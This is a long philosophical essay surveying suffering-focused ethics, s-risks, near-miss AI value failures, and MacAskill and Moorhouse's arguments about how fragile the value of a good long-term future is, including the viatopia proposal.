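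Longer life changes the result again, because years gained can be weighed directly against years lost. For example, a woman with forty years left might be offered a gamble with a one-in-three chance of dying now and a two-in-three chance of living another four hundred years. If she took it, she would live about 267 more years on average. She might reasonably accept this for herself, but it hardly follows that a company may accept it for everyone else. Barnett agrees that a short pause would be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, but he doubts it would.

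Bentham's Bulldog suggests a settlement like Pearce's, in which humans keep the solar system and a good share of resources, while morally reflective AIs decide what happens in the rest of space. This would suit someone who is loyal to humanity and has no strong wishes about distant galaxies. But like Pearce's settlement, it lasts only as long as the stronger side respects it, so that person still has to care what her successors want.

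## The view that avoiding suffering matters more than filling space with good things

Yudkowsky, the hedonists and Barnett disagree about what would make a large future good, but all would regard a universe without minds as a great loss. Other writers would call it a fairly good result, because nothing in it would suffer. They care most about how much suffering a successor would cause. Some suspect that a successor with no interest in minds would be safer than one that cares about minds but gets something wrong.

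Lukas Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and "upside-focused" if it mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. He compares several futures that last equally long. In one, life on Earth goes on as it is now, factory farms included. Two others are paradises without suffering, one confined to Earth and one spread across many galaxies. In the worst, civilisation spreads through space, 90% of a vast population suffer moderately, the other 10% suffer strongly or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.

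People with upside-focused and downside-focused views can rank these futures in the same order and still disagree about how much better one is than another. People with upside-focused views see the largest gap between the galactic paradise and everything else, while those with downside-focused views see it between the galactic disaster and everything else. On a downside-focused view, making the disaster one percentage point less likely could therefore do far more good than ending all suffering on Earth.

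People with upside-focused and downside-focused views also disagree about the order of the outcomes once Gloor adds a flawed paradise, in which 1% of lives are constant misery. Someone with an upside-focused view would rank it close to the perfect paradise. Someone with a weakly downside-focused view would rank it about level with life on Earth continuing as it is, and someone with a strongly downside-focused view would rank it well below that, toward the disaster.

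### Whether happiness can make up for agony

Magnus Vinding disputes the common assumption that enough happiness can always outweigh extreme suffering in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*. He says that, as far as he knows, the classical utilitarians Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick never argued for this assumption or discussed it. A chapter of his book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) argues that creating happiness is wrong when doing so causes suffering.

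Such views vary in strength. One person might count a unit of suffering ten times as heavily as a unit of happiness. Another might let happiness outweigh headaches but not suffering beyond a certain intensity, a cutoff philosophers call a lexical threshold. Several pieces in Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) discuss such priorities. Someone else might think that happiness is good only because it is the absence of suffering, in which case an empty universe would be no worse than one full of happiness.

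Gloor estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He admits that the two are hard to compare, since presumably nobody has felt either extreme.

Many people would say from experience that the worst pain is much more intense than the best pleasure. Gloor mentions an evolutionary explanation that would make this experience a poor guide to the far future. An animal that could give itself pleasure at will might stop looking for food, but few animals would torment themselves even if they could. Natural selection would therefore have limited pleasure more tightly than pain, and engineers might remove the limit. Others think the difference is inherent to pleasure and pain, and that creating happiness will never be as urgent as stopping agony, however intense the happiness becomes.

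### Scoring three futures

Suppose, despite Knutsson's doubts, that happiness and suffering have a common unit. If w is the weight on suffering, then

score = happiness − w × suffering

The table shows scores for a flawed paradise, a more troubled civilisation of the same size, and a universe of paperclips in which nothing feels anything. The amounts are invented.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 10 | Score if w = 100 |
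|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed paradise | 990 | 10 | 980 | 890 | −10 |
| Troubled civilisation | 800 | 200 | 600 | −1,200 | −19,200 |
| Unfeeling paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A future scores above zero only if it has more than w units of happiness for each unit of suffering, where w is the weight. With a weight of 10, the paperclips beat the troubled civilisation. With a weight of 100, they also narrowly beat the flawed paradise, which has 99 units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

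If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, a future with a high enough ratio of happiness to suffering is still better than nothing, however large w is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. If each unhappy being suffers as much as each happy one enjoys, this future is better than nothing as long as w is below ten billion. The possibility of such a future still counts as an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. If the unhappy beings are in agony, someone who thinks that nothing outweighs agony would prefer a universe of paperclips.

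In draft work that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill provisionally estimates that bads such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. At a weight of 4, the troubled civilisation scores 0 and the flawed paradise 950. At a weight of 10, they score −1,200 and 890. He suspects that securing great goods is usually more important than preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain. He expects future agents to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things.

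He also thinks astronomical suffering is hard to prevent, and notes that many people who work on it have decided they are "clueless" about what would help. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding is sceptical of that conclusion, and argues that even someone who accepts it could be guided by virtues.

### Minds used as tools

A future controlled by a paperclip maximiser has zero value only if nothing the maximiser builds can suffer. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) doubts that it would avoid creating suffering. A generally intelligent maximiser would need engineers to design its factories and robots to run them, and it might experiment on sentient creatures. Parts of its software, which he calls "suffering subroutines", might work enough like the pain systems in our brains to suffer. It might also simulate evolution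 on many planets to learn what kinds of aliens it could meet, or simulate wars to plan for them. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might feel pain.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, explain that artificial workers might feel pain because pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence that didn't care about suffering could therefore build workers that feel pain if they were more efficient than workers that don't. If the workforce of a paperclip universe has 5 units of suffering and no happiness, and suffering has a weight of 100, that universe scores −500, far below the flawed paradise's −10. Gloor, however, expects uncaring agents to create a great deal of both happiness and suffering, because they would do so much.

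Vinding's *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* gives some grounds for thinking that fewer things can suffer. He notes that some people seem unable to feel pain or suffering because of a genetic condition, though their brains are full of cells, signals and information processing. He concludes that none of these is enough by itself, and that suffering probably requires quite specific structures. This is reassuring about very simple programs, but less so about robots with something like an animal's pain system or detailed simulations of animals.

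Humans might use minds as tools too. Tomasik thinks that if humans or their descendants settle space, there is about a 70% chance they will cause more suffering than they prevent. Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any such animals. A civilisation that used far more of each star's energy than living things do could also run vastly more minds than it rescued. Total suffering would then probably rise unless very few of those minds suffered.

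The comparison changes if aliens would otherwise settle the same region. In one of Tomasik's examples, aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, and humans who kept control of their civilisation would cause 0.5. If there is an even chance that humans lose control to something as bad as the aliens, human settlement causes an expected 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. Human settlement then reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident.

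### Cruelty and threats

Some agents might want others to suffer. Gloor imagines a future in which everyone, including a few sadists, gets an astronomical share of resources to use as they like. Tomasik worries about the spread of religious values under which torturing unbelievers forever is just.

An agent could also use suffering as a threat. If it wanted another agent's galaxies, it might threaten to create whatever that agent most hated. Threats against a paperclip maximiser would target paperclips and hurt nobody, but threats against a compassionate AI could involve torturing people. Gloor therefore counts such threats among the dangers of successfully giving an AI human values if other powerful agents lack them.

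### Almost getting human values right

Tomasik's essay on near misses, on his website Reducing Suffering, discusses AIs that come close to sharing human values but have something wrong. His extreme example, which he hopes is unrealistic, is an AI with a perfect representation of human values and one misplaced minus sign. It would work against those values as hard as its makers wanted it to promote them. It would fill the galaxies with torment, and the result would be worse the more accurately its makers had described their values.

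A small slip of this kind did damage in 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A member of the campaign's IT staff meant to reply that the email was "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate". The hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have been harmless.

Tomasik's slightly more realistic example is an AI told to create as many happy minds as possible. It misunderstands happiness slightly, so the minds it creates have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. They would suffer much less intensely than the victims of the misplaced minus sign, because the AI isn't trying to hurt them, but there could be an enormous number of them.

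Someone who prioritises avoiding suffering can therefore think it worse for a successor to inherit some human values than none. A paperclip maximiser would create minds only where they were useful for making paperclips. An agent that inherited our wish for a universe full of life would create as many minds as it could, and one mistake in the design might make them all miserable. Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single value can reduce the worth of the future to almost nothing, but on a suffering-focused view it can make the future far worse than nothing.

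Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, an AI's values would be far from ours, and with perfect research they would match ours exactly. Whether more research raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how far the research has already come.

He also considers whether trying to give an AI compassion could backfire. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, a compassionate AI could prevent at most that millionth. Trying to build one would therefore do more harm than good in expectation if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that a misplaced minus sign would make the AI cause the maximum possible suffering.

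Soares, by contrast, guessed that such outcomes are rare, and his odds for an AI with the wrong goals give astronomical suffering almost no probability. One reason to agree with him is that many people are trying to make the future good and hardly anyone is trying to make it hellish, so a hellish future would require quite specific mistakes.

But Soares counted any chance below 0.5% as "about 0", and 0.5% is five thousand times one in a million, so both he and Tomasik could be right. The argument against compassion depends on the default amount of suffering being tiny. If uncaring agents used enough suffering minds as tools to bring the default to 1% of the maximum, the attempt would do more harm than good only if the chance of a misplaced minus sign were above 1%. Someone who expects a paperclip maximiser to have a vast and miserable workforce therefore has less reason to prefer it to a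 near miss.

Tomasik himself isn't sure that near misses would involve more suffering overall. An almost-aligned AI might avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate an animal being eaten alive if that were useful. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering.

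Gloor thinks alignment research is neutral or slightly good from a downside-focused perspective, and strongly good if researchers take care to avoid the worst failures. He advises researchers to build systems that people can still correct, and not to put a full account of human values into early systems that may be flawed.

Even an AI whose values perfectly matched present human values might not prevent suffering. Leighton and Veldran (2026) warn in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that such an AI could make society's current moral failings permanent. Gloor gives the example of an AI whose makers settle too early on a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds.

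### The charge of preferring an empty universe

Many people would reject any view on which a lifeless universe is better than a civilisation where 99% of people are very happy. Gloor admits that a downside-focused view gives little reason to prevent human extinction, and that many people might give up the view rather than accept this. He replies that morality can include both concern about suffering and respect for other people's goals. Most people want humanity to continue, so he says people with downside-focused views shouldn't increase the risk of extinction.

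He also thinks a nuclear war or pandemic would probably only delay the settlement of space. He puts the chance of this at roughly 80 to 93%, and suspects that the civilisation that recovered would be more likely to cause astronomical suffering.

Tomasik recommends a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering let others settle space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. He would rather have a good chance of getting some of what he wants than a tiny chance of getting all of it. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres, agrees that astronomical suffering belongs in the discussion. But it warns that people may take sceptical arguments too seriously, and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

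These are good reasons not to act on a preference for an empty universe, but they don't make the preference itself easier to accept. Gloor also describes a view that would avoid this preference by judging the history of the universe as a whole and limiting how much value it can have. On this view, a long record of discovery and a high proportion of happy lives would count in a civilisation's favour, so the flawed paradise could rank above the paperclips despite its 1%.

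### Pain that people accept

People often accept pain for the sake of something better. A runner finishes a marathon on blistered feet and is glad she did. This is consistent with giving suffering moderate extra weight. It is also consistent with a lexical threshold, above which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, if blisters fall below it. But anyone who believes in such a threshold has to explain why one person's suffering just above it matters more than that of a million people just below it. Every child also has some chance of a life with unbearable pain, and if no amount of happiness can make up for that chance, it is hard to see how anyone could be justified in having children.

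One reply is that the runner chose her pain and benefits from it herself, while in a large civilisation some people would suffer and others would be happy. Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, published on Reducing Suffering, compares settling space to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He thinks the comparison is too charitable to space settlement, because he expects it to involve far more suffering for each unit of happiness than Omelas has.

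The comparison is also unfair because the happiness of the 99% in the flawed paradise need not depend on the misery of the other 1%. If it doesn't, people with almost any values would want to help the 1% and keep everything else. Gloor agrees that this is usually the best approach, but it doesn't settle what to prefer if nobody will help the 1%.

Some people would leave the question to our descendants, who will know more and could decide not to settle space if they concluded that suffering mattered most. Gloor gives this argument some weight but thinks people exaggerate it, because descendants wise enough to make that choice, and with enough control to carry it out, would already have avoided most of the bad futures. He is more worried about futures in which things go wrong by accident and compassionate people never get control. Tomasik expects that if most people suddenly found an enormous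 new source of computing power, they would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

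## The view that even human-controlled futures would probably lose most of their value

A future could stay under human control, contain hardly any suffering, and still be worth very little compared with what it might have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that we should expect this unless somebody deliberately and successfully aims for the best outcome. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has more than half the value of a best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it has more than 90%. They think both are narrow targets. People might still hit a narrow target by coming to agree about what is best or by trading with one another, but the essay covers only how big the target is.

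### A utopia with something missing

Their test case is common-sense utopia, a peaceful society of a hundred billion happy and free people. Its members can choose from a wide range of groups and cultures, science continues without endangering anyone, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Many people would be content with this future, thinking that wealth and freedom are enough and that it doesn't much matter what people do with them.

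In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), their forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) offer a choice between this utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that their intuitions strongly favour the utopia. But they think those intuitions are mistaken, and that the utopia could have serious flaws that nobody living in it would notice.

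A human-controlled future could lose most of its value by being too small. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, a society that stays around one star misses nearly all the value it could have had. None of its members would complain, because empty galaxies make nobody worse off. Few people today think a society would be better just for being bigger, even if the extra people would be glad to exist.

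A human-controlled future could also lose most of its value through its treatment of digital minds. People might own minds that enjoy their work, switch them off when a job ends, and give them much poorer lives than they could easily have had. If death or ownership is bad in itself, that would be an enormous wrong, since digital minds would probably far outnumber biological ones. Giving them full rights would also be risky, because digital minds can multiply quickly. If they could vote, they would soon be the majority and run most of society. Someone who thinks human values are especially important might see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

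A mistake about wellbeing could be even harder to notice. An objective list theorist would consider the hedonist's best future largely wasted, and vice versa. Future people could also engineer their own and their children's preferences so that mediocre lives fully satisfied them, and asking them whether anything was missing would then not reveal the mistake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of blindness is normal. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, brutal punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. They add that the present contains a catastrophe according to almost every moral outlook. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers think most of humanity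 follows the wrong faith. These outlooks can't all be right, but anyone who holds one of them already believes that a society can go badly wrong while most of its members think it is doing fine. Greater wealth would prevent some of these harms, such as the child deaths, but it wouldn't settle whose interests count.

A few people may also end up with nearly all the galaxies if whoever reaches a galaxy first can claim it. If everyone gets an equal share and can't trade, many galaxies will go to people who have no use for them. A tolerant society might still ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Many of these choices have no option that is safe on every reasonable view. An environmentalist might want to keep most of space as a nature reserve, while someone else might think this wastes billions of planets that could have held flourishing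 lives.

The essay also has an explanation for why utopia feels closer than this. People tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, but when they get it, they find something else missing. This habit may well distort our judgement of futures. But people who have it would find something missing in a near-best future too, so their dissatisfaction is little evidence of how far away such a future is.

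### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could remove most of a future's value even if everything else goes well, because that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They give the example of six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. They think individual lives are a bit like this. A woman who has good health, close friends and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression is only one problem away from the best life available today, yet her wellbeing may be closer to the average than to the best.

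Their toy model has N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean of each factor is then ½. When factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so

mean value of the future = ½ × ½ × … × ½ (N times) = 2^(−N)

With five factors, this is 1/32, or about 0.03. The table compares it with a version in which the five factors are always equal.

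| | Five independent factors | Five factors that always match |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.995 |

In the independent version, half of all futures score below 0.01, but a few excellent ones pull the mean up almost to the 75th percentile. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half the value of the future at the 99.9th percentile.

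The real factors probably aren't independent. A society that reasons well about digital minds will probably also reason well about wellbeing, and a mad dictator could ruin everything at once. When all the factors match, the mean is the average of x⁵ for x between 0 and 1, which is 1/6. That is more than five times the mean for independent factors, even though each factor's average is the same. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse also says that correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future. So the model is pessimistic partly because it treats moral mistakes as independent. If they mostly have a common cause, such as bad institutions for settling disagreements, removing that cause would do far more good than the independent version implies.

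The even spread between 0 and 1 is also an assumption. If a careful society could count on scoring between 0.8 and 1 on every factor, the mean with five independent factors would be 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Some factors also may not be able to reduce the total to zero. A universe with no conscious beings might well be worthless however free and varied it was, but most of us would say that a universe of happy people who are all alike still had some value.

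Another objection is that no factor in the model can be negative, so it leaves out every future that is worse than extinction. A better model would let one factor, such as the quality of experience, go below zero and treat the others as multipliers. If every factor could run from −1 to 1, two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, and a cruel tyranny would count as a good society. If quality is evenly spread between −0.5 and 1, its mean is 0.25, and with four ordinary factors the mean value of the future is 0.25 × 1/16, or about 0.016, half what it was before. More importantly, whenever quality is negative, a larger civilisation is a worse one. Including bad futures therefore supports the claim that we will probably fall short, but it also makes it riskier to improve one factor at a time, especially if that factor is how much of the universe people control.

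### Twice the resources, twice the value

The product model illustrates fragility but doesn't prove it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more systematic argument. They ask how the maximum value a civilisation could achieve grows with the resources it controls, which depends on the moral view. They call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if only a narrow range do.

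On a linear view, using twice the resources equally well gives twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way but no other galaxy would achieve one twenty-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, so a mostly-great future has to use most of the galaxies within reach.

To achieve a mostly-great future, a civilisation also has to use its resources in nearly the best way. On a linear view, each region contributes to the total independently of what happens elsewhere. There must then be some arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. It might be a planet with a history lasting many ages, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If a civilisation uses all the resources, its score is the average efficiency of its uses, where the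 best use has an efficiency of 1. If people fill every galaxy with free and happy societies that are 1% as efficient as the best arrangement, they score 0.01. If they turn 40% of the galaxies over to the best arrangement, they score 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.01) = 0.406, which still isn't mostly-great.

So a great deal depends on whether the best use is far more efficient than the ordinary good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that it is, because many things have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest. Examples include wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said much the same about the seconds before his epileptic fits, though they suspect both men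 were exaggerating. Finally, they cite Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's small survey of people's most intense experiences, but none of this is evidence about how efficiently someone could design a good mind.

They add that anyone unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should act as if it does, since averaging a fat-tailed distribution with a thin-tailed one still gives a fat tail. This is correct, but it doesn't make a disappointing future likely. Someone who is 90% sure that happy human societies are about as efficient as anything could be should also be 90% sure that a universe full of them would be mostly-great. The 10% chance that she is wrong can dominate her decisions only if she thinks far more value is at stake in that case.

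Someone with a linear view might also decide that the best use of resources is to look for a way of creating infinite value, or to bargain with whoever might be simulating our universe, rather than to fill the galaxies. She would presumably try the most promising ideas first, so each extra galaxy would be worth less to her than the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a good future, on her view, would still have to pursue one very unusual goal, and hardly any futures would.

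### Putting a ceiling on value

Many people find linear views fanatical. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia around one star has only about 10⁻²² of the value of a near-best future. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, therefore has about 10¹⁷ times the expected value of a guarantee of that utopia.

Bounded views avoid this by limiting how much value there can be. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, most of these views still aren't easygoing, although it might seem that a modest civilisation could get close to the limit.

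It matters what the ceiling applies to, and the natural choice is the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably much bigger than the part we can see, and may be infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Ours would then add very little to the total, and over a short enough stretch any smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose the value of the universe is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of good in it, so that value rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling of 1. If distant aliens already supply x = 1, and we could add at most a millionth to that, then using half our resources would get us 50.00001% of the gain from using all of them. The view is therefore almost linear over the range we can affect, and about as fussy as a linear view.

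The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. This matches the common intuition better, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 100 units of value, with equal probability. One policy adds 10 units for certain. Another adds 111 units if the rest contains 0, and destroys 89 if it contains 100. The second policy gives the universe a better prospect, an even chance of 11 or 111 instead of 10 or 110. But if the ceiling on humanity's contribution is low, the first policy ranks higher, because the gain of 111 hardly counts while the loss of 89 does.

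If we accept that, we have to decide how good and bad things combine. We could apply the ceiling to the goods and a similar limit to the bads, then subtract the second result from the first. Alternatively, we could subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the ceiling to what is left. To see the difference, let f(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is measured in stars' worth of flourishing or misery. One flourishing star is then halfway to the ceiling of 1.

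| Future | Goods and bads counted separately: f(goods) − f(bads) | Bads subtracted first: f(goods − bads) |
|---|---|---|
| One flourishing star and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² flourishing stars and 1 miserable one | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10²² flourishing stars and 10 miserable ones | 0.09 | almost 1 |
| 5 × 10²¹ miserable stars and one more flourishing star than that | almost 0 | 0.5 |

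If we count goods and bads separately, a single bad star among 10²² is enough to stop the future from being mostly-great. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent. If misery counts for more than flourishing, an even smaller amount of it is enough. On this view, the future can be mostly-great without being large, but only if it contains almost nothing bad.

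If we subtract the bads first, the view really is easygoing. But the last row of the table shows a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. In a universe split almost evenly between joy and misery, one extra happy star raises the value from about the level of extinction to that of common-sense utopia. They also think such views may favour extinction. If value has a ceiling but no floor, the worst futures can be far worse than the best are good. In one of their examples, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, so a roughly 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst would cancel out a near-certainty of the best. A floor would prevent this, but then adding any amount of suffering to a world that was already terrible enough would hardly matter.

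A commenter called OscarD proposed avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying the average wellbeing in the universe by a function of population that levels off, so that one more star with happy inhabitants changes almost nothing. MacAskill agreed this works and said the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version of it. But the ceiling would still have to apply to humanity's own contribution, and MacAskill thought the view would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

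### Which premise to attack

A critic who holds a linear view can do little to defend common-sense utopia, because it is so small. She would do better to challenge the claim about efficiency, which has little evidence behind it. If rich human societies are at least half as efficient at producing value as anything else, a civilisation that fills the reachable galaxies with them will be mostly-great.

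For everyone else, the step to challenge is the dismissal of views on which value has a low ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject these views, the only easygoing kind, because they are "narrow" and have strange consequences. Narrowness is a weak objection, since we can describe any number of moral views, and one narrow view may be more plausible than all the broad families combined. The strange consequences are real, but linear views have strange consequences too, which MacAskill has since set out himself.

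Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is MacAskill's draft of a theory meant to replace the total view. According to the total view, a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus enough lives barely worth living. The total view also implies that we should prefer a monoculture. MacAskill compares a world of many different people, all with very good lives, with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest of them. The varied world seems better to him. But raising everyone in it to the level of the happiest person should make it better still, since this benefits some and harms no one. The resulting world has as many people at each level of wellbeing as the world of copies. If only those numbers matter, the two are equally good, so the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

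MacAskill avoids this conclusion by supposing that each additional experience of the same kind adds less value. He compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel. Each good experience is a small lamp that lights its own spot and those nearby, up to a maximum brightness, and the best future lights as much of the wheel as it can. On this view, a universe of identical blissful moments would be a poor one. But the view doesn't obviously make a near-best future easier to reach, because each experience lights only a very small part of the wheel, and a society around one star might leave nearly all of it dark.

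If every view has strange consequences, we have to be unsure which is right, and the result depends on how we combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal confidence in three views, one with no limits on value, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the view without limits and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is 0.53, which is enough for the utopia to count as mostly-great.

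The essay rejects this average because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times bigger than they had thought. Under this average, anyone who learned this would have had to give the view without limits less than a billionth of its former weight in ordinary decisions, which does seem absurd. But the alternative methods give different results. The essay compares a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, with a bold plan that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the cautious plan. A method that equalises how much each view's values typically vary favours it only slightly, and a method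 that compares the views in pairs strongly favours the bold one.

A footnote in the essay suggests a possible objection. Before learning anything about the universe, someone with an unlimited view would want most of her influence in universes where it is possible to create far more value than in ours, and would accept very little influence here in exchange. If that is the right way to share out influence, the easygoing views should mostly guide what we do. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because there is no agreed method for such comparisons, and without one the case against common-sense utopia persuades only people already inclined to a linear view.

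### Survival or a better future

MacAskill uses the pessimistic estimate to argue about priorities. He treats the expected value of the future as roughly S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with almost no value, and F is the future's expected value if we do avoid one. If S is 80% and F is 10% of the value of the best feasible future, the expected value of the future is about 8% of the best feasible.

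- As things stand, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- If someone ended the risk to survival completely, it would be 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 2 percentage points.
- If someone made the future as good as it could be but left the risk alone, it would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 72 points.

Perfecting the future gains 36 times as much. In general, ending the risk gains (1 − S) × F and perfecting the future gains S × (1 − F), so there is more to gain from raising whichever of S and F is lower. Someone who thought a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 90% of the value of the best future would put survival first.

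But nobody can perfect the future, and the totals don't measure what a year's work would achieve. If a project could cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, that would be worth 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. To do equally well, a project to improve the future would need to raise F from 10% to 10.25%. That increase is small, but it means making the whole future better by a fortieth, in a direction we can predict, for as long as civilisation lasts.

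MacAskill accepts that this is the weak point, writing that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here". He replies that work on AI safety and on preventing engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people put serious effort into it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether that effort had made anyone safer. The question is fair, because a field can gain researchers and ideas without reducing risk.

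Carl Shulman raised a deeper difficulty in August 2025, in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. If value is the product of very many factors, people will get many of them wrong whatever we do. Multiplying the future's value by ten might then only raise it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the value of the best possible future. If instead a wiser and richer civilisation would get most things right without our help, then preventing a catastrophe or a whimsical permanent dictatorship secures nearly all the possible value. Shulman concluded that we should care most about the worlds where value isn't fragile.

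MacAskill answered that the benefit of improving one factor depends on how many factors there are. In the toy model, making one factor perfect always doubles the mean. With five factors, the mean rises from 1/32 to 1/16, a gain of 3 percentage points. With a hundred, it rises from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 16 × 10⁻³¹, a negligible gain. He thinks the most useful case may be one with only a few factors, and adds that people could focus on worlds where all the factors but one are already right, or on changes that improve all the factors together. This answer saves the argument by assuming that value is less fragile. It also implies that the more extreme the claim about how much we stand to lose, the less reason it gives anyone to work on the problem.

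Another objection is that it seems perverse to call common-sense utopia nearly worthless when it would be incomparably better than the world today. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that many futures which score badly would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". A future full of happy people can still score 0.0001 because the maximum is so high.

That is a good defence of the number, but we also use the number to compare the utopia with gambles on extinction, and it is why improving the future looks so much more valuable than surviving. Suppose a woman thinks hard and still prefers the utopia for certain to a 10% chance of the best future. If her only reason is that it would be wrong to gamble with other people's lives, she can accept the low score. If she thinks the utopia is the better prospect, she values it at more than 0.1 and should redo the comparison with her own figure.

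### Viatopia

If we don't know what the best future is, we can't aim directly for it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, recommends aiming instead for an intermediate stage called a viatopia, a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. MacAskill compares a viatopia to a good education, which is useful to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life.

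He contrasts this with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it. Utopianism has a bad record, and he expects our descendants would find any utopia we designed today abhorrent. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks protopianism won't be enough if superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once. For example, we might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to make wiser decisions.

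A viatopia would have what MacAskill calls societal primary goods, after the philosopher John Rawls's term for things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. One version is the "long reflection" that MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted, a safe and stable period in which people work out what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill thinks it might not need to last very long with advanced AI to help.

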